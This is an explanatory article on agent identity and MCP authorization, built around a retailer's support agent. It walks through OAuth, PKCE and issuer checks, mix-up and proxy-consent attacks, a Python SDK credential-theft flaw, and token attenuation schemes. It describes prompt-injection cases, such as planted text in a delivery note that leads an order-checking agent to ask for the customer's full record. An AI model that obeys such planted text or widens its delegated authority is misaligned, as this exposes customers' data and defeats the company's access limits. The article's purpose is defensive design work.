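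One person on the security team should be able to suspend an agent without waiting for Carol. A mistaken suspension creates some manual work for the support team, but a delay during an attack could do far more harm. Restoring the agent is less urgent and can require two people.

A status change in the registry has no effect until the systems that issue and accept credentials act on it. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems, could spread the change. SCIM doesn't authenticate anyone or authorize calls. Only a test can show how soon access actually ends.

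Approvals also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six security agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, describes a scenario similar to the retailer's case. An organisation gives a ticket-handling agent a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at startup. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the old authorization decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

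A yearly review would be too slow to catch such a change. The retailer can instead decide in advance which events require fresh approval, and what happens in the meantime:

| Event | Until someone approves the change |
|---|---|
| A server adds a tool | The new tool stays blocked |
| A permitted tool's description or arguments change | The agent cannot use that tool |
| A server's account gains wider access | The agent cannot use that server |
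| The retailer wants a new model or host version | The old version stays in use |
| Someone asks to add users, data sources or a new purpose | The old limits stay in force |
| The owner leaves | A named deputy takes over |
| The review date passes | The retailer suspends the agent |

The retailer can detect a changed description by fingerprinting each tool's name, description and argument schema when it approves the tool. The host or a gateway then checks every new tool list against these fingerprints and withholds any tool that doesn't match. The retailer should take the fingerprints using the support agent's own identity, because a server may show different callers different lists.

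The fingerprint would still match if the operator of the parcel-tracking server changed the code behind the tool but left its description unchanged. The retailer can approve an exact version of any package it runs itself, but with a remote server it has to rely on the operator's notice of changes and on its own limits on what the tool receives.

Fingerprints also change after harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling mistake. Blocking one tool for an hour is tolerable, but if the whole agent were suspended each time, reviewers would soon learn to approve everything.

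### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre issued the May guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

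They also recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a network connection prove their identity with certificates, for every call between agents and from agents to services. That would stop a stranger from posing as the support agent, but the certificates identify only the two programs, so the retailer would still need delegation to add Alice's name to the request. Local MCP servers that communicate over stdio have no network connection to protect with mutual TLS, but any calls they make to a database over a network do need that protection.

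The agencies advise giving an agent the minimum scope for its approved tasks and checking permission for each action, because an old approval can be abused if the system checks only at startup. Agents must not change their own privileges, and they should not delegate authority without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

The agencies' broadest recommendation, that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, may be the hardest to follow. A strict reading would rule out the support agent, however good its registry entry, because it reads a customer's address and order history. A looser reading would allow it because it drafts and recommends while Alice decides. The guidance is advice and does not settle the question, so the retailer should record which reading it adopted and who accepted the risk.

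### NIST's concept paper and later work

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. It sets no requirements for companies. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. Three possible use cases concern agents used inside a company for everyday staff work, security and software development.

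Several of the paper's questions concern the inventory record: which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The project's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the support agent but not a shopping agent that a customer sends to the retailer's website.

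The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's August post, which drew on those responses, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

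On 15 September, NIST (2026) also announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines are for US federal agencies and cloud providers, but the retailer faces the same problem of stolen tokens.

NCCoE is still defining its agent project. In November 2026 the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"), offered a summary of the comments. NCCoE was inviting further feedback on a rolling basis and had not yet published a draft project description. The eventual practice guide should contain worked examples built with commercial products, but a company that deploys agents now has to design its own record.

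### Unregistered agents

This much paperwork may lead people to skip registration. If a review takes three weeks, an engineer can instead create a personal API key and run a local server the same afternoon. The registry would then cover the cautious teams but miss those that most need review.

There seem to be no published figures on how often strict registration has this effect, but the incentive exists. NIST describes strong pressure to deploy agents quickly and notes that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get one working. It also argues that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will continue to share credentials. NIST was writing about consumer agents there, but the same reasoning applies to employees.

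The approved route therefore has to save the engineer time. The retailer could let staff register an agent themselves in a few minutes if it uses only test data and cannot send anything outside the company. Staff would enter an owner, a purpose and a list of tools in a form, and the system would issue short-lived credentials automatically. That is quicker than persuading a database administrator to hand over a key. Carol's agent, which reads real customer records, would still need a human review, and the retailer could promise an answer within two working days.

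Staff who already run unregistered agents need a reason to declare them. A temporary amnesty that lets them keep their agents running during review would probably uncover more agents than threatening discipline.

Convenience won't persuade everyone to register, so the agencies' advice to refuse unregistered agents and keys also matters. Once the customer database rejects every key that isn't in the registry, the engineer's shortcut no longer works there, though it could still work elsewhere. An employee can paste exported customer records into an agent on a personal account, and neither the registry nor the database will detect it. The retailer can make that less likely by restricting who may export records.

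## Granting an agent access to an MCP server

Carol's registry entry lists the tools the support agent may use, but the agent still needs an access token for each of its three MCP servers. The MCP specification describes how a client can get a token for a server it has never contacted. Most of the steps are meant to keep a code or token from reaching the wrong party.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so whoever runs a server decides whether any of these steps happen. A database server that answers every caller still conforms to the specification. Local stdio servers should skip the flow and use credentials from their environment, like the `DB_KEY` in the engineer's configuration file. Alice would see no consent screen for such a server, and its key would expire only if the database's administrators had set an expiry date. For its remote servers, the retailer has to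 set its own rule that requests without a token are refused.

### From the first refusal to the first result

When Alice hands over ticket 4821, the agent's client sends its first call to the customer database server without a token. The server refuses it with a response like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://customers.retailer.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
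  scope="customers:read"
```

The header gives the address of a metadata document and the scope the client should request. Without that scope, the client would fall back on requesting every scope the server publishes. The metadata document lists the authorization servers that can issue tokens for this server, here only `login.retailer.example`. Dissanayaka explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that the client therefore never has to guess where to ask for permission.

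This lookup creates its own risk because a hostile MCP server can supply addresses inside the company's network. A client running in the retailer's data centre might then fetch cloud credentials from one of those addresses and leak them in an error message. The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends that clients block requests to private addresses.

Next, the client fetches the authorization server's metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. The metadata also includes the server's identifier, called the issuer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject the metadata if this issuer differs from the one the client used to build the metadata's address. If an attacker's website serves metadata with `login.retailer.example` as the issuer, the client must therefore reject it.

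The client now has to identify itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) offers three ways:

- With pre-registration, an administrator gives the client an identifier in advance. This suits the retailer, which runs both the support console and the authorization server.
- With a Client ID Metadata Document, the identifier is a web address. The authorization server fetches the document there to learn the client's name and the redirect addresses to which it may send the result of a sign-in. This suits a client and a server with no earlier relationship.
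- With Dynamic Client Registration, the client submits its details and receives an identifier on the spot. The July 2026 revision deprecated this method, but it still works.

In each case the authorization server must compare the redirect address in a request with the registered one, so an attacker can't simply substitute another website. But this check doesn't prove which program sent the request. Malicious software on Alice's laptop could present a well-known client's metadata address and wait for the result on a local port, and Alice would see that client's name on the consent screen. The authorization server must therefore display the host name in the redirect address, and the specification recommends an extra warning when that address is on the user's own machine.

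Before opening the sign-in page, the client prepares a check known as PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a random secret, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge. It keeps the verifier and sends only the challenge. The sign-in request looks roughly like this, without the usual encoding:

```
https://login.retailer.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=support-console
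  &redirect_uri=https://console.retailer.example/callback
  &scope=customers:read
  &resource=https://customers.retailer.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=(hash of the verifier)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=(random value)
```

Alice signs in, reads which client is requesting what access, and agrees. The authorization server then sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code. The client should check that the `state` value has come back unchanged, which stops an attacker from getting the client to accept the result of a sign-in that Alice never started.

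The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE makes an intercepted code useless by itself, because the client must also present the verifier, and the authorization server checks that the verifier hashes to the earlier challenge. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE.

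Once the client has checked who issued the code, it exchanges the code for an access token. It repeats the `resource` parameter, which names the one MCP server the token is for, and the authorization server should make that server the token's audience. The client then resends its original call with the token attached, and it must attach the token to every later call. The database server validates the token and its audience before doing anything else. If the token has expired or belongs to another service, the server responds with another 401. If the token is valid but lacks a required scope, the server should respond with a 403, which can lead to step-up authorization.

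The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking Alice again. The 15-minute lifetime in Carol's record doesn't apply to the refresh token, so a thief who copies it could keep access for much longer. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

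The agent repeats the process for the ticket and e-mail servers. Alice might agree to all three on Monday and not see another consent screen that week. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent only when the user grants it, while the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Alice's consent to `customers:read` therefore doesn't show that she wanted the agent to open any particular customer's record.

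### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

PKCE relies on the client sending the code and verifier to the right authorization server, but a client that uses several can send them to the wrong one. Suppose the operator of the outside parcel-tracking server is hostile and runs its own authorization server. When Alice connects, that authorization server redirects her browser to the retailer's real login page. She signs in, and the retailer's authorization server returns a valid code. Because the client started the login with the parcel company's authorization server, it sends the code and verifier there.

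This is a mix-up attack. The attacker can now exchange the code for a token at the retailer's authorization server. An earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that the `resource` parameter doesn't help either when the attacker's authorization server intercepts the request to the honest one.

The July 2026 revision closes most of this gap with an `iss` value that identifies the issuer of the code. The client records the expected issuer before opening the browser. If the response contains `iss`, the client must compare the two and stop if they differ. It must also stop if `iss` is missing but the authorization server's metadata indicated that it would be included.

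If the metadata does not indicate that the authorization server sends `iss`, and the response lacks it, the client may proceed and the attack still works. The specification currently recommends that authorization servers send `iss` but does not require it, although its maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later revision. The retailer should therefore confirm that its own authorization server sends `iss`, because even an up-to-date client cannot compensate for a missing value.

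### Tokens meant for other services

The audience check requires the retailer's database server to reject tokens issued for the e-mail server. If the database server accepted any valid token from the company's authorization server, an intruder on the e-mail server could collect the tokens that Alice's client sends there and use them to read customer records.

An MCP server must not forward the client's token either. If the database server used Alice's token to get a customer's delivery history from a separate order system, the order system would have to accept tokens issued for another service. Anyone holding such a token could then call the order system directly and bypass the database server's limits, such as a cap on the number of requests. The order system's log might also attribute the request to the wrong program.

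The specification instead requires a separate token for the order system, with the database server acting as the client. That token doesn't automatically carry Alice's name. Including her name requires a token exchange, which is part of the topic of passing on authority.

Audience checks work only if the authorization server sets the audience correctly. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026), a vulnerability notice from March, describes a failure in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. Its authorization component ignored the `resource` parameter and issued tokens for a base address that several servers shared. A client could therefore reuse a token that the user had granted for one server on the others, even if each server checked the audience correctly.

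### Proxies that share one client identifier

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. The retailer's e-mail server, for example, might pass requests to a cloud mail provider. The provider sees one client, the proxy, no matter how many MCP clients connect through it. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes how an attacker can exploit this to use Alice's earlier consent. The attack needs all four of these conditions:

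1. The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the provider's authorization server.
2. MCP clients can register dynamically with the proxy, and each gets its own identifier.
3. After the first consent, the provider's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser.
4. The proxy sends users on to the provider without first asking whether they approve of the particular MCP client.

Say Alice approved the proxy last month. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own website as the redirect address, and sends Alice a link. When she clicks it, the provider's authorization server finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's identifier and skips the consent screen. It returns a code to the proxy, and the proxy sends its own code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the e-mail server as Alice.

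The remedy is to require the user's consent for each client. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved and check that record before sending the user to the provider. Its consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show the redirect address. Alice would then see that she was being asked to let an unfamiliar program read her mail, and could refuse.

The proxy must also tie the approval to the browser that gave it. Mondoo, a security company, lists a FastMCP flaw that let attackers approve their own client and then capture the resulting GitHub sign-in link. If a victim opened that link, GitHub could skip its consent page because the victim had already authorised the proxy. FastMCP didn't check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one that had given consent. A proxy can prevent this by storing a random, single-use value in the browser after approval and requiring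 the same value on return.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes flaws of this kind that allowed account takeovers in production remote MCP servers. The company reported them in July and August 2025, and vendors fixed them in late September. The retailer can remove the second condition by pre-registering its clients and turning dynamic registration off, but it should still require consent for each client in case someone later turns registration back on.

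### When the company decides

Individual consent makes Alice responsible for deciding what software may do with the retailer's customer data. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional extension, moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their work accounts. At the retailer it would work like this:

1. Alice signs in to the support console through the identity provider. The console keeps the signed proof of her identity.
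2. When the agent needs the customer database, its client sends that proof to the identity provider and requests an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed grant for this user and this server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy, for example that only support staff may connect to the database server. If the policy allows the connection, it issues the ID-JAG.
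4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the database server's authorization server, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time and issues an ordinary access token.

From then on the client calls the database server as before, and the server still has to check the token's audience.

| | Individual consent | Enterprise-Managed Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Alice | Administrators, through a policy |
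| Who can revoke access | Alice or an administrator, separately for each server | Administrators, in one place |
| What Alice sees | A screen naming the client and the access | Nothing after she signs in |
| A likely mistake | She approves more than the task needs | One broad rule gives the whole team too much |

The OAuth specialist Parecki (2025) presents the missing consent screens as an advantage because users no longer face one for every server. Administrators can also shut off an agent's access to an internal tool at the identity provider. The extension's documentation describes this revocation as immediate but doesn't explain what happens to access tokens already in use. Unless the database server can detect the change, it would presumably accept Alice's token until it expires, up to 15 minutes later under Carol's record.

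Alice no longer sees a consent screen, so if an administrator adds the parcel-tracking server to the policy, her agent can start using it without her knowing or having a chance to object. Consent screens are weak protection when people approve them out of habit, but an employee who reads one can ask why a drafting tool needs permission to delete customers. The retailer could instead list the agent's current servers and scopes on a page in the console. Someone other than the administrator who writes the policy should also review it, because one mistake now affects every user it covers.

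InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* reports that the extension is now stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta have adopted it. Both the identity provider and the MCP server have to support it, so a company may still need individual consent for some servers. InfoQ also stresses that the extension controls connections, not individual actions. Once the agent has its token, the extension doesn't check which customer the agent looks up.

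### Agents with no user

The agent that sorts tickets at 2 a.m. has no user to approve a consent screen and no employee sign-in to start the enterprise flow, so it uses OAuth's client credentials method. It presents its own credentials to the authorization server and receives a token in its own name. The credentials can be a stored secret or a statement signed with a private key. The private key is safer because the agent never has to send it.

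PKCE and the `iss` check don't apply here because no authorization code passes through a browser. The token still needs an audience, which the MCP server must check. The only human approval is the one an administrator gave when registering the agent, so the scopes in that registration deserve more scrutiny than those on Alice's consent screen.

If a server requires another scope at night, the specification allows the agent either to request it or to abort. The sorter should abort and leave the ticket for the morning, because an automatic request might succeed without anyone considering it, which would make the original limit pointless.

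### The September 2026 flaw in the Python SDK

Agents with no user were also the most exposed to a serious flaw in MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK). The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported it on 29 September. Affected versions didn't always check the sign-in details that an MCP server supplied. A malicious server could name an authorization server that the attacker ran, or supply metadata that named the real authorization server but gave the attacker's address for collecting tokens.

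The client then sent the attacker its client secret, authorization code and PKCE verifier. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, showed in a test that an attacker could exchange these for a valid token. A user would have seen only the genuine login page. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 when a person has to sign in and 7.5 when no one does, because an agent with no user sends its credentials without anyone's approval.

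The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the fixes are in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. For agents that run without a user, upgrading has no effect until the developer adds an `issuer=` setting that names the authorization server the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about a missing setting, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers also need to clear stored client registrations once, and to replace the client secret if the client may have connected to an untrusted server.

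Billieres had described the same kind of attack on an MCP SDK on a personal blog in March. Following the specification's rules on checking metadata and keeping credentials with their own issuer would have stopped both versions of the September attack, so the failure was in the library. If the ticket sorter uses the Python SDK, the retailer should both check the version number and look for the `issuer=` setting in its code.

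### How the rules changed

Part of the difficulty is that the rules have changed with every revision.

| Revision | Main authorization changes |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| 26 March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | MCP servers point clients to an authorization server, and clients must send the `resource` parameter |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become a recommended way to identify clients, and servers can ask for further scopes as needed |
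| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check `iss` when it is present and keep credentials separate for each issuer, and Dynamic Client Registration becomes deprecated |

The Model Context Protocol project said the `resource` requirement in its June 2025 revision was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. According to Parecki, the same revision meant that MCP servers no longer had to sign users in or issue tokens, because a dedicated authorization server took over both jobs.

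Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the latest changes contain no fundamentally new ideas and mostly spell out established OAuth practice. They should therefore be easier to adopt for a company whose identity team already runs OAuth. But Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. For this reason, the retailer's record for each server should state which revision of the specification that server implements.

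### How many servers use OAuth

The best available measurement, from May 2026, is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find candidates, then contacted each one to confirm that it was a live MCP server. Of the 7,973 confirmed servers, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 40.55% offered their tools without authentication.

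Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer-management system that let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The percentages are for servers visible on the public internet, so they are little guide to private ones like the retailer's. The study came out before the July revision and doesn't give the date of its scan.

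The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a client with any redirect address. In one case they examined, this let an attacker send a victim a sign-in link and receive the resulting code. On 72 of the 119, the consent page did not show the redirect address, so at least 67 servers had both flaws.

Zhou and colleagues found 81 servers that let a caller leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it. The authorization server has to refuse such requests even if the client uses PKCE correctly, because an attacker can write a sign-in link without a challenge and then redeem the stolen code without a verifier.

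The study does not show that every OAuth-protected MCP server has a flaw. All 119 servers supported dynamic registration, which accounts for the most common problem, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls. Still, the 119 were working services that had adopted OAuth, so a supplier's statement that its server "uses OAuth" is poor evidence that the checks described above are in place.

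### Kale's criticism of the July revision

Nik Kale, who builds agent systems that connect to company tools, thinks the latest MCP revision makes such mistakes more dangerous. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, a September article for VentureBeat, Kale (2026) argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. The revision removes sessions, so servers pass identifiers, called handles, through the conversation. Kale argues that if an attacker plants or reads a handle through prompt injection, that handle is a valid credential.

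The specification contradicts that last claim, because it forbids servers from accepting a handle as authentication. It also recommends, but does not require, that servers tie each handle to the user in the verified token. If an attacker learns the number of Alice's draft e-mail and presents it with a different user's token, a server that does this refuses the call. A server whose developers ignored the recommendation could behave as Kale describes.

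The tie also does not help if text in the ticket causes Alice's own agent to alter her draft, because the call then comes with her token. The old sessions would not have stopped that either.

Sessions were also less protective than Kale's account implies. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python SDK's older session handling that let anyone who learned a session's identifier send messages on it, whatever token they used. According to OSV (2026), a vulnerability database, stateless deployments were unaffected. The old session identifier could therefore have the same weakness that Kale worries about in handles. Nwodo and Garg (2026) also note that sessions were not necessarily the source of identity or authorization.

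Kale also argues that network tools cannot detect the new attacks. The Agentic AI Foundation takes nearly the opposite view, that the revision lets platform teams govern MCP like the rest of their infrastructure. Each is right about different attacks. A gateway can block `delete_customer` by name, and Kale's own table makes the gateway responsible for inspecting every call. But the tool's name doesn't show whether a draft number belongs to Alice, so the e-mail server has to check that.

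Kale's warning about MCP Apps is harder to dismiss. This extension lets a server supply interactive web pages that the host displays, and an attacker may be able to store a malicious script in one. The authorization flow doesn't prevent this, because the script comes from a server the user has already approved. The host limits the damage by running the page in a sandbox, and extensions are off by default. The retailer can leave MCP Apps off, because the support agent only needs to return text.

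Kale is right that developers now have more to check on each call, but wrong to suggest that the protocol used to do this work for them. The risk is greatest for servers that relied on the session to identify the caller. Before the retailer moves such a server to the July revision, its developers need to find every place where the code looks up the user from the session and change it to use the verified token.

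## Passing authority on to other agents and services

A single access token covers one client calling one server, but work on ticket 4821 can involve more agents and servers. Suppose the support agent starts a second agent, the order checker, to find out whether the parcel was damaged in transit. The order checker calls `read_order` on the customer database server, which fetches the delivery history from a separate order system. Alice's request then passes through three programs before it reaches the order system.

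What the order system can learn about the request depends on the credential that the database server presents:

| Credential | What the order system sees | Whose access it can block |
|---|---|---|
| A shared key | The account `orders-app` | Everyone's at once |
| Alice's identity alone (impersonation) | Alice | Alice's |
| A delegated token | Alice, with the database server acting for her | Alice's or the database server's |

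With a shared key, the order system can't apply Bob's regional limits. Impersonation lets it apply them, but if the order checker malfunctions and requests thousands of orders for Alice, the order system can't block the checker without also blocking her.

### Exchanging one token for another

The database server can't forward the order checker's token, but it can trade it for a new one under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693. The request looks roughly like this, with the token types and the usual encoding left out:

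```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.retailer.example
Authorization: (the database server's own credentials)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(the token the order checker sent)
&actor_token=(a token identifying the database server)
&resource=https://orders.retailer.example/api
&scope=orders:read
```

The subject token identifies the person the request is for, and the actor token identifies the program that will act. The authorization server validates both. It should also check the database server's own credentials, since otherwise anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others. The request should name only one service, because a request that lists three scopes and two services is a request for every scope at both services.

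Leaving out the actor token turns delegation into impersonation, because the new token then identifies only Alice. Even when the request includes one, the authorization server decides whether to name both parties. The retailer should therefore decode an issued token and look. For this chain it should contain:

```
{"iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
 "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example/api",
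 "exp": (10:05),
 "scope": "orders:read",
 "sub": "alice",
 "act": {"sub": "customer-db-server",
         "act": {"sub": "order-checker",
                 "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}}}}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies Alice as the subject. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, the database server. The `act` claims nested inside it identify earlier actors, with the oldest innermost. The order checker got its own token through an earlier exchange of the same kind.

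### Which claims count in a decision

Under the standard, the order system may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. It can refuse the call if the token has expired, has the wrong audience or lacks the required scope. It can also refuse if Alice may not see the order, or if the database server may not act for her. The nested actors are informational, so they are useful in a log, but the order system may not refuse a call because of them.

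If security staff suspended the order checker a minute ago, the order system still must not refuse the call just because a nested claim lists the order checker. The authorization server can refuse earlier, during the token exchange, because the token the database server submits still lists the order checker as the current actor. A rule about who may take part in a chain therefore belongs at the authorization server.

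The standard also defines a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. If the claim in Alice's token names the support agent, the authorization server can reject an exchange that would let another program act for her.

None of this narrows the authority as it is passed on, so the retailer has to add its own rule to do that. The `scope` parameter is optional, and the standard leaves the contents of the new token largely to local policy. It also keeps no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the new one can expire later than the old one.

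### Narrowing authority at every hop

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time it is passed on, and Otsuka and colleagues treat it as the defining constraint on delegated identity. The authority at hop *i* has four parts: the permitted operations *O*, the objects they may touch *R*, the period of validity *T*, and the number of further hand-offs *d*. The rule for the next hop is:

```
O(i+1) ⊆ O(i)     R(i+1) ⊆ R(i)     T(i+1) ⊆ T(i)     d(i+1) < d(i)
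```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For ticket 4821, the three hops could look like this:

| Hop | Who receives authority | Operations | Objects | Valid | Hand-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent | `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `read_order`, `draft_email` | The ticket, its customer and her orders | 10:00–10:15 | 2 |
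| 2 | Order checker | `read_order` | The damaged order | 10:03–10:08 | 1 |
| 3 | Database server, to call the order system | `read_order` | The damaged order | 10:04–10:05 | 0 |

Now suppose the order contains a delivery note with planted text that asks for the customer's full record. The order checker follows it and tries to pass on both `read_order` and `read_customer` at hop 3. The attempt fails because `read_customer` is not among the operations at hop 2.

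Alice's grant at hop 1 includes `read_customer`, so a check against that grant alone would have allowed the request. Each hop therefore has to be compared with the previous one.

A support agent that passes on all four operations still satisfies the rule, because a set is a subset of itself. The comparison also requires names that mean the same thing on both sides. The database server's `read_order` becomes `orders:read` at the order system, where that scope covers every order the retailer has shipped. Unless the token also carries the order number, the last hop widens the authority even though the two names look equivalent. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, can carry structured details of this kind.

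Surapani and colleagues point out that chains can also branch and merge. Suppose a support agent may refund up to 100 dollars and starts two helpers, each with the same limit. Neither helper has more authority than the agent that started it, but together they can refund 200 dollars unless the system enforces the limit on a shared running total.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, the authorization server issues each narrower token, so it's the natural place to apply the rule. The retailer would configure it to refuse any operation or object that the subject token doesn't cover, cap the new expiry time at the old one, and lower the number of hand-offs left. RFC 8693 has no claim for that number, so the retailer would have to define one. Each hand-off then requires a request to the authorization server, so the chain stops if that server is down.

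Some token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. Macaroons do this with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and each holder adds restrictions:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only read_order")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires 10:08")
```

The support agent adds the two restrictions and passes them on with only *s2*. The order checker can add a third restriction, but it can't remove either of the first two because it can't calculate *s1* or *s0* from *s2*. The receiving service starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and checks every restriction. Because this requires *K*, any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one.

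Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, and each new block can only restrict what the earlier ones allow. The receiving service needs only the issuer's public key to start checking the chain.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | Authorization server | Holder | Holder |
| Server request at each hop | Yes | No | No |
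| Can a service that checks tokens forge them? | No | Yes | No |

These formats prevent a later agent from widening a token but don't require any agent to narrow one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, notes that the choice of scope may depend on a model. If the ticket's text has already misled the support agent's model, the model may pass on all of the agent's authority. Ordinary code in the host should therefore choose the restrictions.

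The Agent Identity Protocol, set out in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), builds on Biscuit. The first block of a token sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-offs. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block that names the recipient, states a purpose and sets equal or tighter limits. In Prakash's example, a coordinating agent may use any tool and spend up to 5 dollars. It gives a research agent two tools and 50 cents, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper one tool and 10 cents. The token travels in an HTTP header, and the MCP server checks the whole chain of blocks before it runs the tool.

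Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including calling a tool outside the delegated scope, replaying an expired token and altering a token. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but did not stop hand-offs that went beyond the permitted depth or had no stated purpose.

This evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Repeating the same check 100 times adds little, and an ordinary token has no depth limit or purpose field to violate, so it was bound to fail those two tests. An agent could also satisfy the purpose check with a meaningless sentence. Prakash did not compare the protocol with a working OAuth system and lists that comparison as future work.

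The speed results are more useful. Checking a single-hop token added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call. When one agent passed a task to another, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of the total of about 2.7 seconds. Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The cryptography is fast enough, though all the tests ran on one computer and so leave out real network delays.

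Among its stated limits, the protocol has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. It can't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has. Its spending ceiling applies to each token and doesn't limit the running total, so it would not prevent the two helpers from refunding a combined 200 dollars.

### Keeping the chain outside the token

A gateway or central engine can track such totals because it keeps its own record. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that holds each agent's permitted resources, action types and data classes, and a list of forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway permits the new agent only the resources, action types and data classes that both the delegating agent's limits and the new agent's role allow. It also forbids every combination on either agent's list.

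Suppose the order checker's role normally allows `read_order` and `search_customers`. The support agent may not search customers, so the intersection of their permissions contains only `read_order`. Each delegation can add forbidden combinations but cannot remove any. If the support agent may not read customer data and then send an external e-mail, nothing it starts may do so either.

Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can affect never grow from one hop to the next. Intersection can't add a resource, the budget ceiling can't rise, and each agent inherits the record of how much of the budget earlier agents have used. The proof covers only a single chain, so agents working in parallel would still have to draw on one shared total.

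Only 99 of the paper's 3,154 evaluation instances test delegation chains, which had two to eight hops. The gateway gave the expected answer in all 99, allowing 23 and refusing 76. Muruaga wrote the scenarios, so the results show that the implementation follows its design, but they are little evidence of how it would handle attacks Muruaga did not think of.

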